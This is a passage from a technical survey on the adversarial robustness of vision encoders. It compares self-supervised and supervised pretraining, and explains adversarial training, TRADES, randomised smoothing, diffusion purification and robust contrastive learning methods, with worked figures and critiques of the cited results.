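For companies that reuse an encoder, the robustness of the finished system matters more than the encoder's robustness on ImageNet. Çağatan and colleagues adapted the eight ResNets to nine smaller datasets, including photographs of aircraft, cars, flowers and food, once with a linear probe and once by fine-tuning. The table gives the average relative loss.

| Pretraining | Probe, per-image attacks | Probe, universal attacks | Fine-tuned, per-image attacks | Fine-tuned, universal attacks |
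|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 56% | 44% | 45% | 38% |
| VICReg | 57% | 49% | 50% | 43% |
| Barlow Twins | 58% | 49% | 50% | 42% |
| BYOL | 59% | 49% | 47% | 41% |
| DINO | 62% | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| SimCLR | 62% | 50% | 51% | 44% |
| SwAV | 63% | 55% | 49% | 46% |
| Supervised | 63% | 55% | 47% | 45% |

With linear probes, the supervised encoder tied with SwAV for last place. After fine-tuning, it tied for second place under per-image attacks but stayed near the bottom under universal ones. Across the eight encoders, the correlation between overall loss on ImageNet and overall loss with a linear probe was 0.94. For fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.93 under universal attacks but only 0.36 under per-image attacks. Fine-tuning seems to change an encoder's response to per-image perturbations much more than its response to universal ones.

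The per-image results for fine-tuning on aircraft and Caltech-101 (photographs of everyday objects) repeat the figures for linear probes on aircraft, apparently because of a copying error. Readers therefore can't check the fine-tuning averages for those two datasets.

The results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Under 40-step PGD at a quarter of a level, the probe on the supervised encoder had the lowest accuracy of the eight on five datasets, including flowers, where it kept 37% and the others kept 47% to 66%. On CIFAR-10 it had the highest, at 36.5%, just ahead of MoCo v3 at 34.4%.

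FGSM at the same budget also favoured the supervised encoder on CIFAR-10, where it lost 53% of its accuracy and the others lost 58% to 79%. It lost least on CIFAR-100 as well. At a budget of one level, the order on CIFAR-10 reversed, with the supervised encoder losing 70% and the others 40% to 52%. Oddly, all seven self-supervised encoders were more accurate at one level than at a quarter of a level. A single step probably overshot the region where they make errors, since PGD at one level reduced the accuracy of all eight encoders to almost zero. The FGSM results on CIFAR therefore don't show which kind of encoder is more robust.

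Çağatan and colleagues used this FGSM attack to test whether the weakness lies in the encoder or in the layer on top. They measured how much the attack changed the direction of the logits and of the embedding, using 1 minus the cosine similarity, and divided the average change for the logits by the average change for the embedding. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 3.1 for SwAV, which lost 79% of its accuracy, and 1.5 for SimCLR, which lost 58%. They calculated a similar ratio for the size of the change. Together, the two ratios explained 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss among the probes and 5% to 52% among the fine-tuned models.

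With only eight encoders, however, two meaningless ratios would explain about 29% of the variance on average. The result for probes is suggestive, and it fits the earlier observation that a short shift in the right direction can do more harm than a long one. But it comes from FGSM attacks at a perturbation budget where other attacks find more errors.

### Segmentation and detection

The advantage of self-supervision is smaller in segmentation. Çağatan and colleagues trained a segmentation network on each frozen encoder and ran seven attacks. On PASCAL VOC, the supervised encoder lost 78% of its score and the others lost 73% to 76%. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the supervised encoder lost 74% and the others lost 75% to 84%. The strongest attack, DAG, reduced every encoder's score on PASCAL VOC to 0.04 out of 100 or less. When the encoders were trained too, the supervised one did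 best on PASCAL VOC, but the group had used a standard ready-made model for it, so its training was not the same as the others'.

Damaging the encoder's output is enough to make segmentation fail. Kowalczuk and colleagues' embedding attack, which ignores the segmentation layer, reduced DINOv2's score to nearly zero. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that their own attacks mainly exploit the segmentation module and not the encoder, which may be true of those attacks.

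In object detection, the supervised encoder did worst in two of three comparisons. On COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, it lost 67% of its score, while the self-supervised encoders lost 50% to 60%. On INRIA Person, a pedestrian detection dataset, it lost 89% when training could change the encoder, while the others lost 72% to 83%. When the encoders were frozen, it lost 79%, and the others lost between 75% and 85%.

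Small differences in these tests probably mean little. On INRIA Person with frozen encoders, Barlow Twins lost 75% and VICReg lost 84%, although their results on ImageNet were almost indistinguishable. If the two encoders had the same weights, the nine-point gap would come entirely from chance differences in training the detector or computing the attack.

### Ordinary corruption

The title of the DINOv2 paper includes the phrase "robust visual features without supervision". "Robust" here means that the features work across many tasks and kinds of image, including degraded ones, not that they resist an attacker. Blur, noise and compression don't depend on the model, so an encoder can tolerate them well and still fail under a much smaller perturbation computed from its gradient.

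Gupta and colleagues tested robustness to corruption separately with ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption. At the mildest level, SimCLR's drop in accuracy was on average 33% larger than the supervised network's, and SwAV's was 12% larger. BYOL did about as well as the supervised network. SimCLR tolerated changes in brightness and contrast better than most other corruptions, as expected, since its training includes similar changes. SwAV was much closer to the supervised network on corrupted images than under PGD, so results for corruption do not reliably predict results for attacks.

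Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured what such changes do to the embeddings of four CLIP encoders and two DINOv2 encoders. They applied nine operations, including JPEG compression, blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at several strengths. They then took the two versions of an image whose embeddings were least alike and calculated

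R = (1 − cos(f(x₁), f(x₂))) / 2.

R is 0 if every version has the same embedding and 1 if two embeddings point in opposite directions. The other measure is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all versions, after scaling each embedding to length 1. It differs from R when embeddings scatter in several directions. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle have an R of 0.75 but a radius of 1, the maximum.

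Liu and colleagues found that the six encoders were generally not robust by either measure. CLIP's vision transformers were more stable than its ResNets of similar size under every operation. Average accuracy fell roughly linearly as R or the radius grew. None of the encoders was trained on category labels, so the study can't show whether supervised pretraining would have made the embeddings more stable.

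The damage was also much smaller than that of an attack. Distortion that imitates frosted glass caused a 9.4% drop in the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier that compares images with category names. Pulfer and colleagues' embedding attack had reduced CLIP's accuracy on the same kind of task to almost zero.

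## Training a classifier to resist attacks

Adversarial training computes new perturbations against a network throughout its training and teaches it to classify the perturbed images correctly. The best classifiers trained this way keep more than 70% accuracy under attack at a budget of eight brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and four on ImageNet. The encoders in the previous comparison had no training against attacks, and every ResNet-50 among them fell below 2% accuracy under PGD at a budget of one level.

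### A maximum inside a minimum

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

min_θ E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],  with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The attacker perturbs the image to maximise the loss (the inner maximum), and the developer chooses weights to minimise that maximum (the outer minimum). For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. The three-pixel "cat" or "dog" classifier gave its cat image a score of 0.40, and the worst perturbation of 8 levels lowers any score by 0.72, which takes this one to −0.32. Adversarial training uses the loss at −0.32, which is 0.87, whereas ordinary training would use the loss at 0.40, which is 0.51. Adversarial training therefore favours weights that limit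 how much a perturbation can change the score.

A deep network has no such formula, so developers approximate the maximum with PGD. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. With the weights fixed, run PGD against the current network, typically for ten steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
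4. Update the weights and discard the perturbed images.

The next batch needs new perturbations because the network has changed. A network trained on a fixed set of adversarial examples could learn to classify those and still fail on new ones.

Step 3 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the inner maximum is exact and unique, because the gradient of the maximum loss then equals the gradient computed with the maximising perturbation held fixed. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem gives a reason to use the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

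### What a training step costs

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass, while an adversarial step with ten PGD steps takes eleven of each. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute, a backward pass takes about two when it computes weight gradients and about one when it only carries the gradient back to the pixels. An ordinary step then takes 3 units. Each PGD step takes 2 units and the final weight update takes 3, so an adversarial step takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units, about 7.7 times as much as an ordinary step.

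In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report a factor of nine. They used a variant called TRADES, which also trains on the unaltered images. This adds about four units, for a total of 27, which agrees with their factor of nine.

On ImageNet, developers save compute by training against a weaker attack. *Generalist++* (2025) used three PGD steps instead of ten, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) used two steps of Auto-PGD. Training with three steps takes about three times as much compute as ordinary training.

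### TRADES

TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, splits robust error into two parts. The first is the share of images a network misclassifies without any attack, and the second is the share it classifies correctly but misclassifies after a perturbation within the budget. Bartoldson's best network, for example, misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. It gets 632 of them wrong without an attack and the other 1,997 wrong only when attacked.

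The TRADES loss has a term for each:

L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, p(x) is the list of confidences for x, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much the confidences for the perturbed image differ from p(x). The constant β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

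Suppose there are two categories, and an attack can lower one network's confidence in the true category from 90% to 50% and another's from 70% to 60%. The first network has an ordinary loss of 0.105 and a divergence of 0.368, while the second has a loss of 0.357 and a divergence of 0.022. The first network is therefore better under ordinary training, but the second has the lower TRADES loss once β exceeds about 0.73. At β = 5, the TRADES loss is 1.95 for the first network and 0.46 for the second.

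Raising β normally lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy, but beyond some point robust accuracy stops improving. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied β for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 71.3% at β = 3 and fell to 70.7% at β = 6. Earlier work had found β = 5 best for convolutional networks, so the best value depends on the architecture.

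### The best current results

In April 2026, Bartoldson's network led the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a residual network with 94 layers that are 16 times the standard width.

The second-ranked entry was the same network with an added operator, MeanSparse, which suppresses small deviations of a feature from its average. MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack that replaced the operator with an approximation in the backward pass lowered accuracy to 73.10%, below the network's accuracy without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists a similar drop, from 44.78% to 42.25%, for another MeanSparse network.

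According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard also uses MeanSparse. Its score of 62.12% may be too high as well. The underlying Swin transformer scored 59.56% without MeanSparse.

Bunzel notes that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, and several published results exceed its top scores. Wu and Song's largest transformer, ViT-L/2, does so on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% with a very large vision transformer. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% under AutoAttack, presumably at the same budget. All three results come from the models' own developers.

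| Test | Model | Year | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.60% | 75.28% (73.10% under the adaptive attack) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

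### More data, larger networks, longer training

The leaderboard's older entries show how CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. The robust accuracy in the next table is the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
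| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra images and a larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and more compute | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

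Most rows differ in several ways at once, but the effect of the extra images can be isolated for the 2020 entry. The same group trained a network of the same size without them, and it reached 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust accuracy. The extra images therefore added about six points of clean accuracy and nine of robust accuracy.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, which is probably too few for adversarial training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical case, in which a small ResNet's robust test accuracy jumped at epoch 100, when the developers first reduced the size of the weight updates, and then fell as training continued. In this pattern, called robust overfitting, the network gets better at resisting perturbations of its training images but worse at resisting perturbations of new ones. To avoid this, developers can stop training early or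 supply so many images that the network rarely sees one twice.

Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 can supply those images, generating any number of new examples of each category from random noise. Wu and Song's group varied the share of synthetic images in training. With real images only, a transformer reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%, and with synthetic images alone it did almost as well. The generator had learned from CIFAR-10's training images, so the gain seems to come from many varied examples rather than outside information.

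Longer training helped that transformer as much as extra size. The smaller version reached 71.3% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs. Switching to the larger version raised this to 72.2%, and tripling the epochs instead raised it to 72.5%. Training the larger version for 10,000 epochs gave the 74.97% in the table. At the group's reported training speed, that run on 32 × 32 pixel images would have taken nearly two days on 256 TPU cores.

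Wang and colleagues applied the same approach to ImageNet with web images. Their network trained on 5.12 billion samples at 84 × 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336, with only two or three attack steps. With patches 14 pixels wide, an 84-pixel image has 36 patches and a 224-pixel image has 256, so the first and longest phase took fairly little compute per image.

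### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For perfect synthetic data, their formula is

L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. (This β is unrelated to the one in TRADES.) A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but nothing in the formula shrinks E. Lower-quality images raise E and make each extra image less useful.

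The formula implied that when the synthetic images are good, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same compute on more images, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights.

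The long-range prediction was that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited compute. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. The record network had used a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction could easily be wrong, because it extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude and is fitted to networks of only one architecture. Wu and Song's transformer has since beaten the record by 1.3 points, which suggests that architecture still matters, but its accuracy remains far below the predicted limit.

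### Do the attacked images keep their labels?

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that attacks on a robust network sometimes change an image so much that its original label no longer fits. They had three people and GPT-4 classify the 2,629 images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. The people then classified the unaltered versions.

The people correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images, and each did at least 21% worse than on the unaltered ones. If they had classified the other 7,371 test images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 would have reached 85.31%.

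The group called an image valid if at least two of the four people gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the perturbation had turned the image into a recognisable picture of another category. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49% and the estimate for people would be 96.46%.

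All three people belonged to the research team, and the images are tiny, so the 7% figure is only a rough estimate. The match with the predicted ceiling is also weaker evidence than it looks, since one number comes from a long extrapolation and the other assumes perfect human answers on images that nobody checked. But the main finding is plausible. An attacker can change an ordinary network's answer long before a person could see why, but to fool a robust network, the attacker often has to make the image look like something else. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to do that, so even a perfect classifier could not score 100% on this test.

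A network that resists attacks can still sort images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reached this conclusion using four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255 and 17 others from RobustBench.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Making a classifier robust can lower its accuracy because the network has to stop using fragile features that predict the label. In the invented example with 10,000 faint features and one visible one, relying on the visible feature alone would lower clean accuracy from 97.7% to 90%.

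Bunzel measured how much accuracy on clean images was lost by all 186 models on four RobustBench leaderboards. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, robust models lost on average 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons use a similar architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The ImageNet comparisons all use the same architecture, but some of the ordinary networks were trained with older recipes, so the true loss there may be larger.

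Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy most in small networks. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *Generalist++* had a clean accuracy of 64% on ImageNet, about 12 points below a normally trained one.

The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk as training sets have grown. Wu and Song's ViT-L/2 reaches 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists as a reference. An ordinary network with the same size and data would probably do better still, since the best ordinary models reach 99.5%. So small datasets and networks caused part of the early loss, and part of it remains.

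Combining networks is another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy from robust training. MixedNUTS mixes the outputs of an ordinary and a robust network and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it requires running both networks.

### Overfitting to the attack and the budget

Training with a single FGSM step instead of ten PGD steps takes less than twice as much computation as ordinary training, and it can work. One such network on RobustBench has 43.21% robust accuracy, almost as much as the network of Mądry and colleagues. But single-step training can also fail suddenly. Training bends the network's loss surface so that one large step no longer finds a harmful perturbation, although several small steps still do. The network's accuracy against the training attack is then very high, but its accuracy under PGD drops to zero.

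Single-step adversarial training is more likely to fail at larger perturbation budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared N-FGSM, a single-step method that adds noise first, with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100. At a budget of 8/255, the single-step network had 22.7% robust accuracy and the PGD network had 23.8%. At 32/255, the single-step network had exactly 0% and the PGD network had 4.1%.

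Even with a strong training attack, protection weakens quickly as the perturbation budget grows. In the same work, ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 gave a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

A classifier's robustness also depends on the norm used to limit perturbations during training. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can change all 3,072 values, but only slightly. An L2 perturbation of length 0.5 is shorter overall, but it can change a single value by half its range, about 16 times as much as the L∞ limit allows. Training only on L∞ perturbations leaves out these larger changes. Schott and colleagues found in 2018 that Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network, though very robust under the L∞ norm, was easy to fool with L2 perturbations or by changing a few pixels.

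Large-scale training seems to help with some norms. Wang and colleagues' ImageNet network has 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks, 70.4% under L2 attacks and 46.7% under L1 attacks. A network with high accuracy under L∞ attacks can therefore be much less accurate under attacks in another norm, though these figures don't show which norm is hardest to defend against, because the attack budgets are in different units.

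### Guarantees from random noise

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, and provable L∞ robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. A small network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for much larger networks, in the L2 norm. The developer takes any base classifier f and defines a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the category that f outputs most often over all possible draws of the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if f outputs this category with probability p > ½, then g gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of

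R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The proof uses the base classifier that would be easiest to attack among all those that output the category with probability p around x. This classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's shift. The boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for a fraction p of the noise to fall on the correct side. If the attacker moves the image by less than this distance, more than half of the noise still falls on the correct side. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84.1%, for example, the radius is 0.5.

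Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the developer estimates it by classifying many noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy gets the same label, the bound is only about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically changes each pixel value by more than 100 on the 0–255 scale.

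The base classifier must therefore classify very noisy images accurately. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images and guaranteed a correct answer at radius 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet test images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 without training anything. They passed each noisy copy through a public diffusion model, which removed the noise in one step, and then through an ordinary public classifier. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise of known strength, which is the kind of noise that smoothing adds. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier f.

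These percentages look similar to the best L∞ results on ImageNet, but the budgets are very different. Changing all d values of an image by ε gives an L2 length of ε√d. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers every L∞ change only up to

ε = 0.5 / 388 ≈ 0.0013 ≈ 0.33/255.

A radius of 0.5 covers a change of a third of one brightness level to every value in the image, or a one-level change to any 16,256 of the values, about 11% of the image. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take a radius of 6.1. With 100,000 copies per image, σ would then have to be at least 1.6, which is larger than the whole range from black to white. A smoothed classifier may well resist L∞ perturbations beyond the guaranteed size, but the proof doesn't cover them. On 32 × 32 images, the same radius of 0.5 covers 2.3/255.

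### Purifying the input with a diffusion model

Purification also uses noise and a diffusion model, but without the guarantee. DiffPure, introduced by Nie and colleagues in 2022, adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, runs the diffusion model's many denoising steps, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is supposed to mask the perturbation, and the denoising is supposed to restore the visible content. The classifier needs no adversarial training, and the method doesn't depend on a particular norm.

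Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 71% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, measured on 512 test images, compared with about 66% for the best adversarially trained network of the time. But a random defence with a long chain of computations is hard to attack properly, as PixelDefend, an earlier purifier, had shown. Backpropagation through all the denoising steps needs a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues approximated the gradient with a method that uses less memory but can be inaccurate.

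Lee and Kim retested DiffPure in 2023. They ran PGD through a shortened version of the denoising process, which let them compute its gradients exactly, and averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise. Robust accuracy fell to about 47%, so much of DiffPure's apparent advantage over adversarial training had come from testing it with a weak attack.

RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop unless they come with a proof of robustness, so its leaderboard doesn't include purification. DiffPure, a purification defence, has 47% accuracy under attack, close to the 44% of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017, but it has to run a diffusion model for every image it classifies.

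## Making a self-supervised encoder robust

Adversarial training of a classifier uses each training image's label both to compute the perturbation and to train the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. The developer of a self-supervised encoder has no labels and may not know which tasks the encoder will be used for, but can still train against perturbations by replacing the classification error with a quantity that depends only on embeddings. This quantity can be a contrastive loss or how far the perturbation moves the embedding. The perturbation is chosen to maximise it, and the encoder is trained to reduce it.

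### Adversarial training with a contrastive loss

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, applied this idea to SimCLR and called the method Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL). One training step runs as follows:

1. Make two random views of each image, a and b.
2. Run PGD on a to maximise its contrastive loss, which makes its embedding less similar to b's and more similar to those of other images. Call the result a′.
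3. Update the weights to bring the embeddings of a, b and a′ together and push those of other images away.

Suppose a has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to b, the second view of the same image, and 0.1 to the only other image in the batch. With τ = 0.5, the contrastive loss is 0.18. If the perturbation changes a to a′, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.7, the loss rises to 1.17 and a′ is closer to the wrong image than to b. No label is necessary, because the correct match is the other view of the same image.

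Some of these perturbations probably teach the encoder little about classification, because the other image may be a false negative from the same category.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with RoCL and given an ordinary linear probe had 83.71% clean accuracy and 40.27% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. SimCLR had 0.63% robust accuracy, and a network adversarially trained with labels had 44.50%. When Kim and colleagues also trained RoCL's linear probe on attacked images, robust accuracy rose to 47.69% and clean accuracy fell to 80.43%.

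They also tried other objectives for the perturbation in step 2. Maximising the squared distance between the embeddings gave 40.12% robust accuracy, almost the same as the contrastive loss, and a higher clean accuracy of 88.35%. Lowering their cosine similarity gave only 9.30% robust accuracy. Robustness therefore depends heavily on the attack used in training, but that attack doesn't have to be contrastive.

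Kim and colleagues report that RoCL also resists perturbations in norms it wasn't trained against. At an L2 budget of 0.5, it kept 63.8% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for the network trained with labels. This comparison is doubtful, because an undefended network kept 13% in the same test, and a strong attack of that size normally reduces such a network's accuracy to almost zero. At half the budget, the network trained with labels was ahead by six points.

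A second method, AdvCL, computes its perturbation on the original image instead of on random crops. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out that the crops RoCL perturbs may show only a small part of the picture, while a real attacker perturbs the whole image. AdvCL trains the encoder to represent four versions of the image similarly: two random views without perturbations, the attacked original, and a version that contains only high frequencies (fine edges and texture).

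AdvCL also gives the encoder a substitute for labels. Before training, Fan and colleagues ran all the images through a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet and grouped the embeddings with k-means, which clusters nearby points. Each image's cluster number became its pseudo-label. They repeated this with 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters and added a separate linear classifier for each clustering. The encoder is then trained to predict the pseudo-labels of attacked images as well as minimise the contrastive loss. The aim is to learn robust features that separate groups of images, since a later classifier will also need to separate images into groups.

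In the paper's experiments with parts of the method, perturbing the original image instead of the crops raised robust accuracy under PGD from at most 43.5% to 50.2%. The pseudo-labels added about 1.6 points of robust accuracy and three of clean accuracy. They worked almost as well when the encoder that produced the clusters had learned from CIFAR-10 alone, so the gain didn't depend on ImageNet. The high-frequency version added less than 0.3 points, which does little to justify the prominence the paper gives it.

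### What a stronger attack leaves

Fan and colleagues tested four kinds of pretraining with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. ACL is another method from 2020 that combines SimCLR with adversarial training. The results in the first three columns come from a linear probe trained on clean images. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the whole network with labels and adversarial training.

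| Adversarial pretraining | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack after adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 79.77% | 44.40% | 42.22% | 46.19% |
| RoCL | 79.90% | 39.54% | 28.38% | 47.88% |
| ACL | 77.88% | 42.87% | 39.13% | 49.27% |
| AdvCL | 80.85% | 50.45% | 42.57% | 49.77% |

PGD overestimated the robustness of the contrastive encoders more than that of the supervised network. Accuracy was 11 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for RoCL, eight points lower for AdvCL, and two points lower for the supervised network. AdvCL's six-point lead over the supervised network shrank to 0.35 points, which is small enough to be chance, so AdvCL matched adversarial training with labels without using any.

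Adversarial fine-tuning removed most of the differences between the three contrastive methods. All three then beat the network pretrained with labels, by 1.7 to 3.6 points. A developer with labels and enough compute for adversarial fine-tuning may therefore still benefit from robust self-supervised pretraining, but the choice of contrastive method matters much less.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because supervised classifiers have since passed 73% under AutoAttack at the same budget, with much larger networks and more data. The small encoders were also much less robust on other data. With a linear probe on STL10, the AdvCL encoder from CIFAR-10 had 25.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 22.26% for the network pretrained with labels. The encoder hadn't trained on STL10's images, just as an encoder that a company downloads usually hasn't trained on the company's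 images.

### Robust encoders resemble each other

Adversarial training also makes encoders trained with different learning methods more similar. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using supervised learning, SimCLR, and supervised contrastive loss. They trained each kind normally and adversarially, then compared the features in the networks' layers.

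Comparing features directly would be misleading, because two networks can represent the same information in a different order or along different directions. Ghofrani and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which avoids this problem. It compares how similar each pair of images is in one layer with how similar the same pair is in another. If X and Y hold the two layers' features for the same images, with one image per row and the average subtracted from every column, the linear form of CKA is

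CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and an overall scale, and 0 if their features are uncorrelated.

Without adversarial training, networks trained by different methods had similar features for attacked images in their early layers but quite different ones in their later layers. After adversarial training, their later layers were much more alike. Each network's features for an attacked image also stayed closer to its features for the clean version, and training with larger perturbations made them closer still.

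This is what we would expect if adversarial training removes fragile features. Li and colleagues had found that the fragile patterns depend strongly on the learning method, so networks that stop using them should have more in common. Ghofrani and colleagues go further and call the shared features a "universal set", which is a strong claim to base on one architecture and two sets of small images. The layers within each robust network also became more alike, so some of the increase in similarity between networks may only mean that robust networks change an image's representation less from layer to layer.

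The similarity between clean and attacked features dropped in the middle layers of the adversarially trained SimCLR encoder, which was also less robust than the networks trained with labels. Adversarial fine-tuning with labels reduced the drop and made the encoder the most robust of the three.

### Hardening an encoder that already works

RoCL and AdvCL have to learn useful features and make them stable at the same time. DeACL, which Chaoning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, does these in two stages. In the first, the developer trains an encoder f₀ with an ordinary self-supervised method, or takes one that already exists. In the second, she keeps f₀ fixed and trains another encoder f to minimise

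D(f(x), f₀(x)) + γ · D(f(x + δ), f(x)),

where D is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and PGD chooses δ within the budget to move f(x + δ) away from f(x). The first term keeps the clean embedding close to the original encoder's. The second makes the clean and attacked embeddings agree, and γ sets its weight. The loss has the same structure as TRADES, with the embeddings of f₀ in place of the labels.

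The first term also prevents collapse, so the second stage needs no other images to push away and no large batches to supply them.

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between the two terms. Suppose one encoder's clean embedding points 10° away from the original, and an attack turns it a further 40°. With γ = 2, its loss is 0.015 + 2 × 0.234 = 0.48. Another encoder's clean embedding is 25° from the original, but an attack turns it by only 15°, so its loss is 0.094 + 2 × 0.034 = 0.16. Training favors the second encoder because its loss is lower, even though it is less faithful to the original on clean images.

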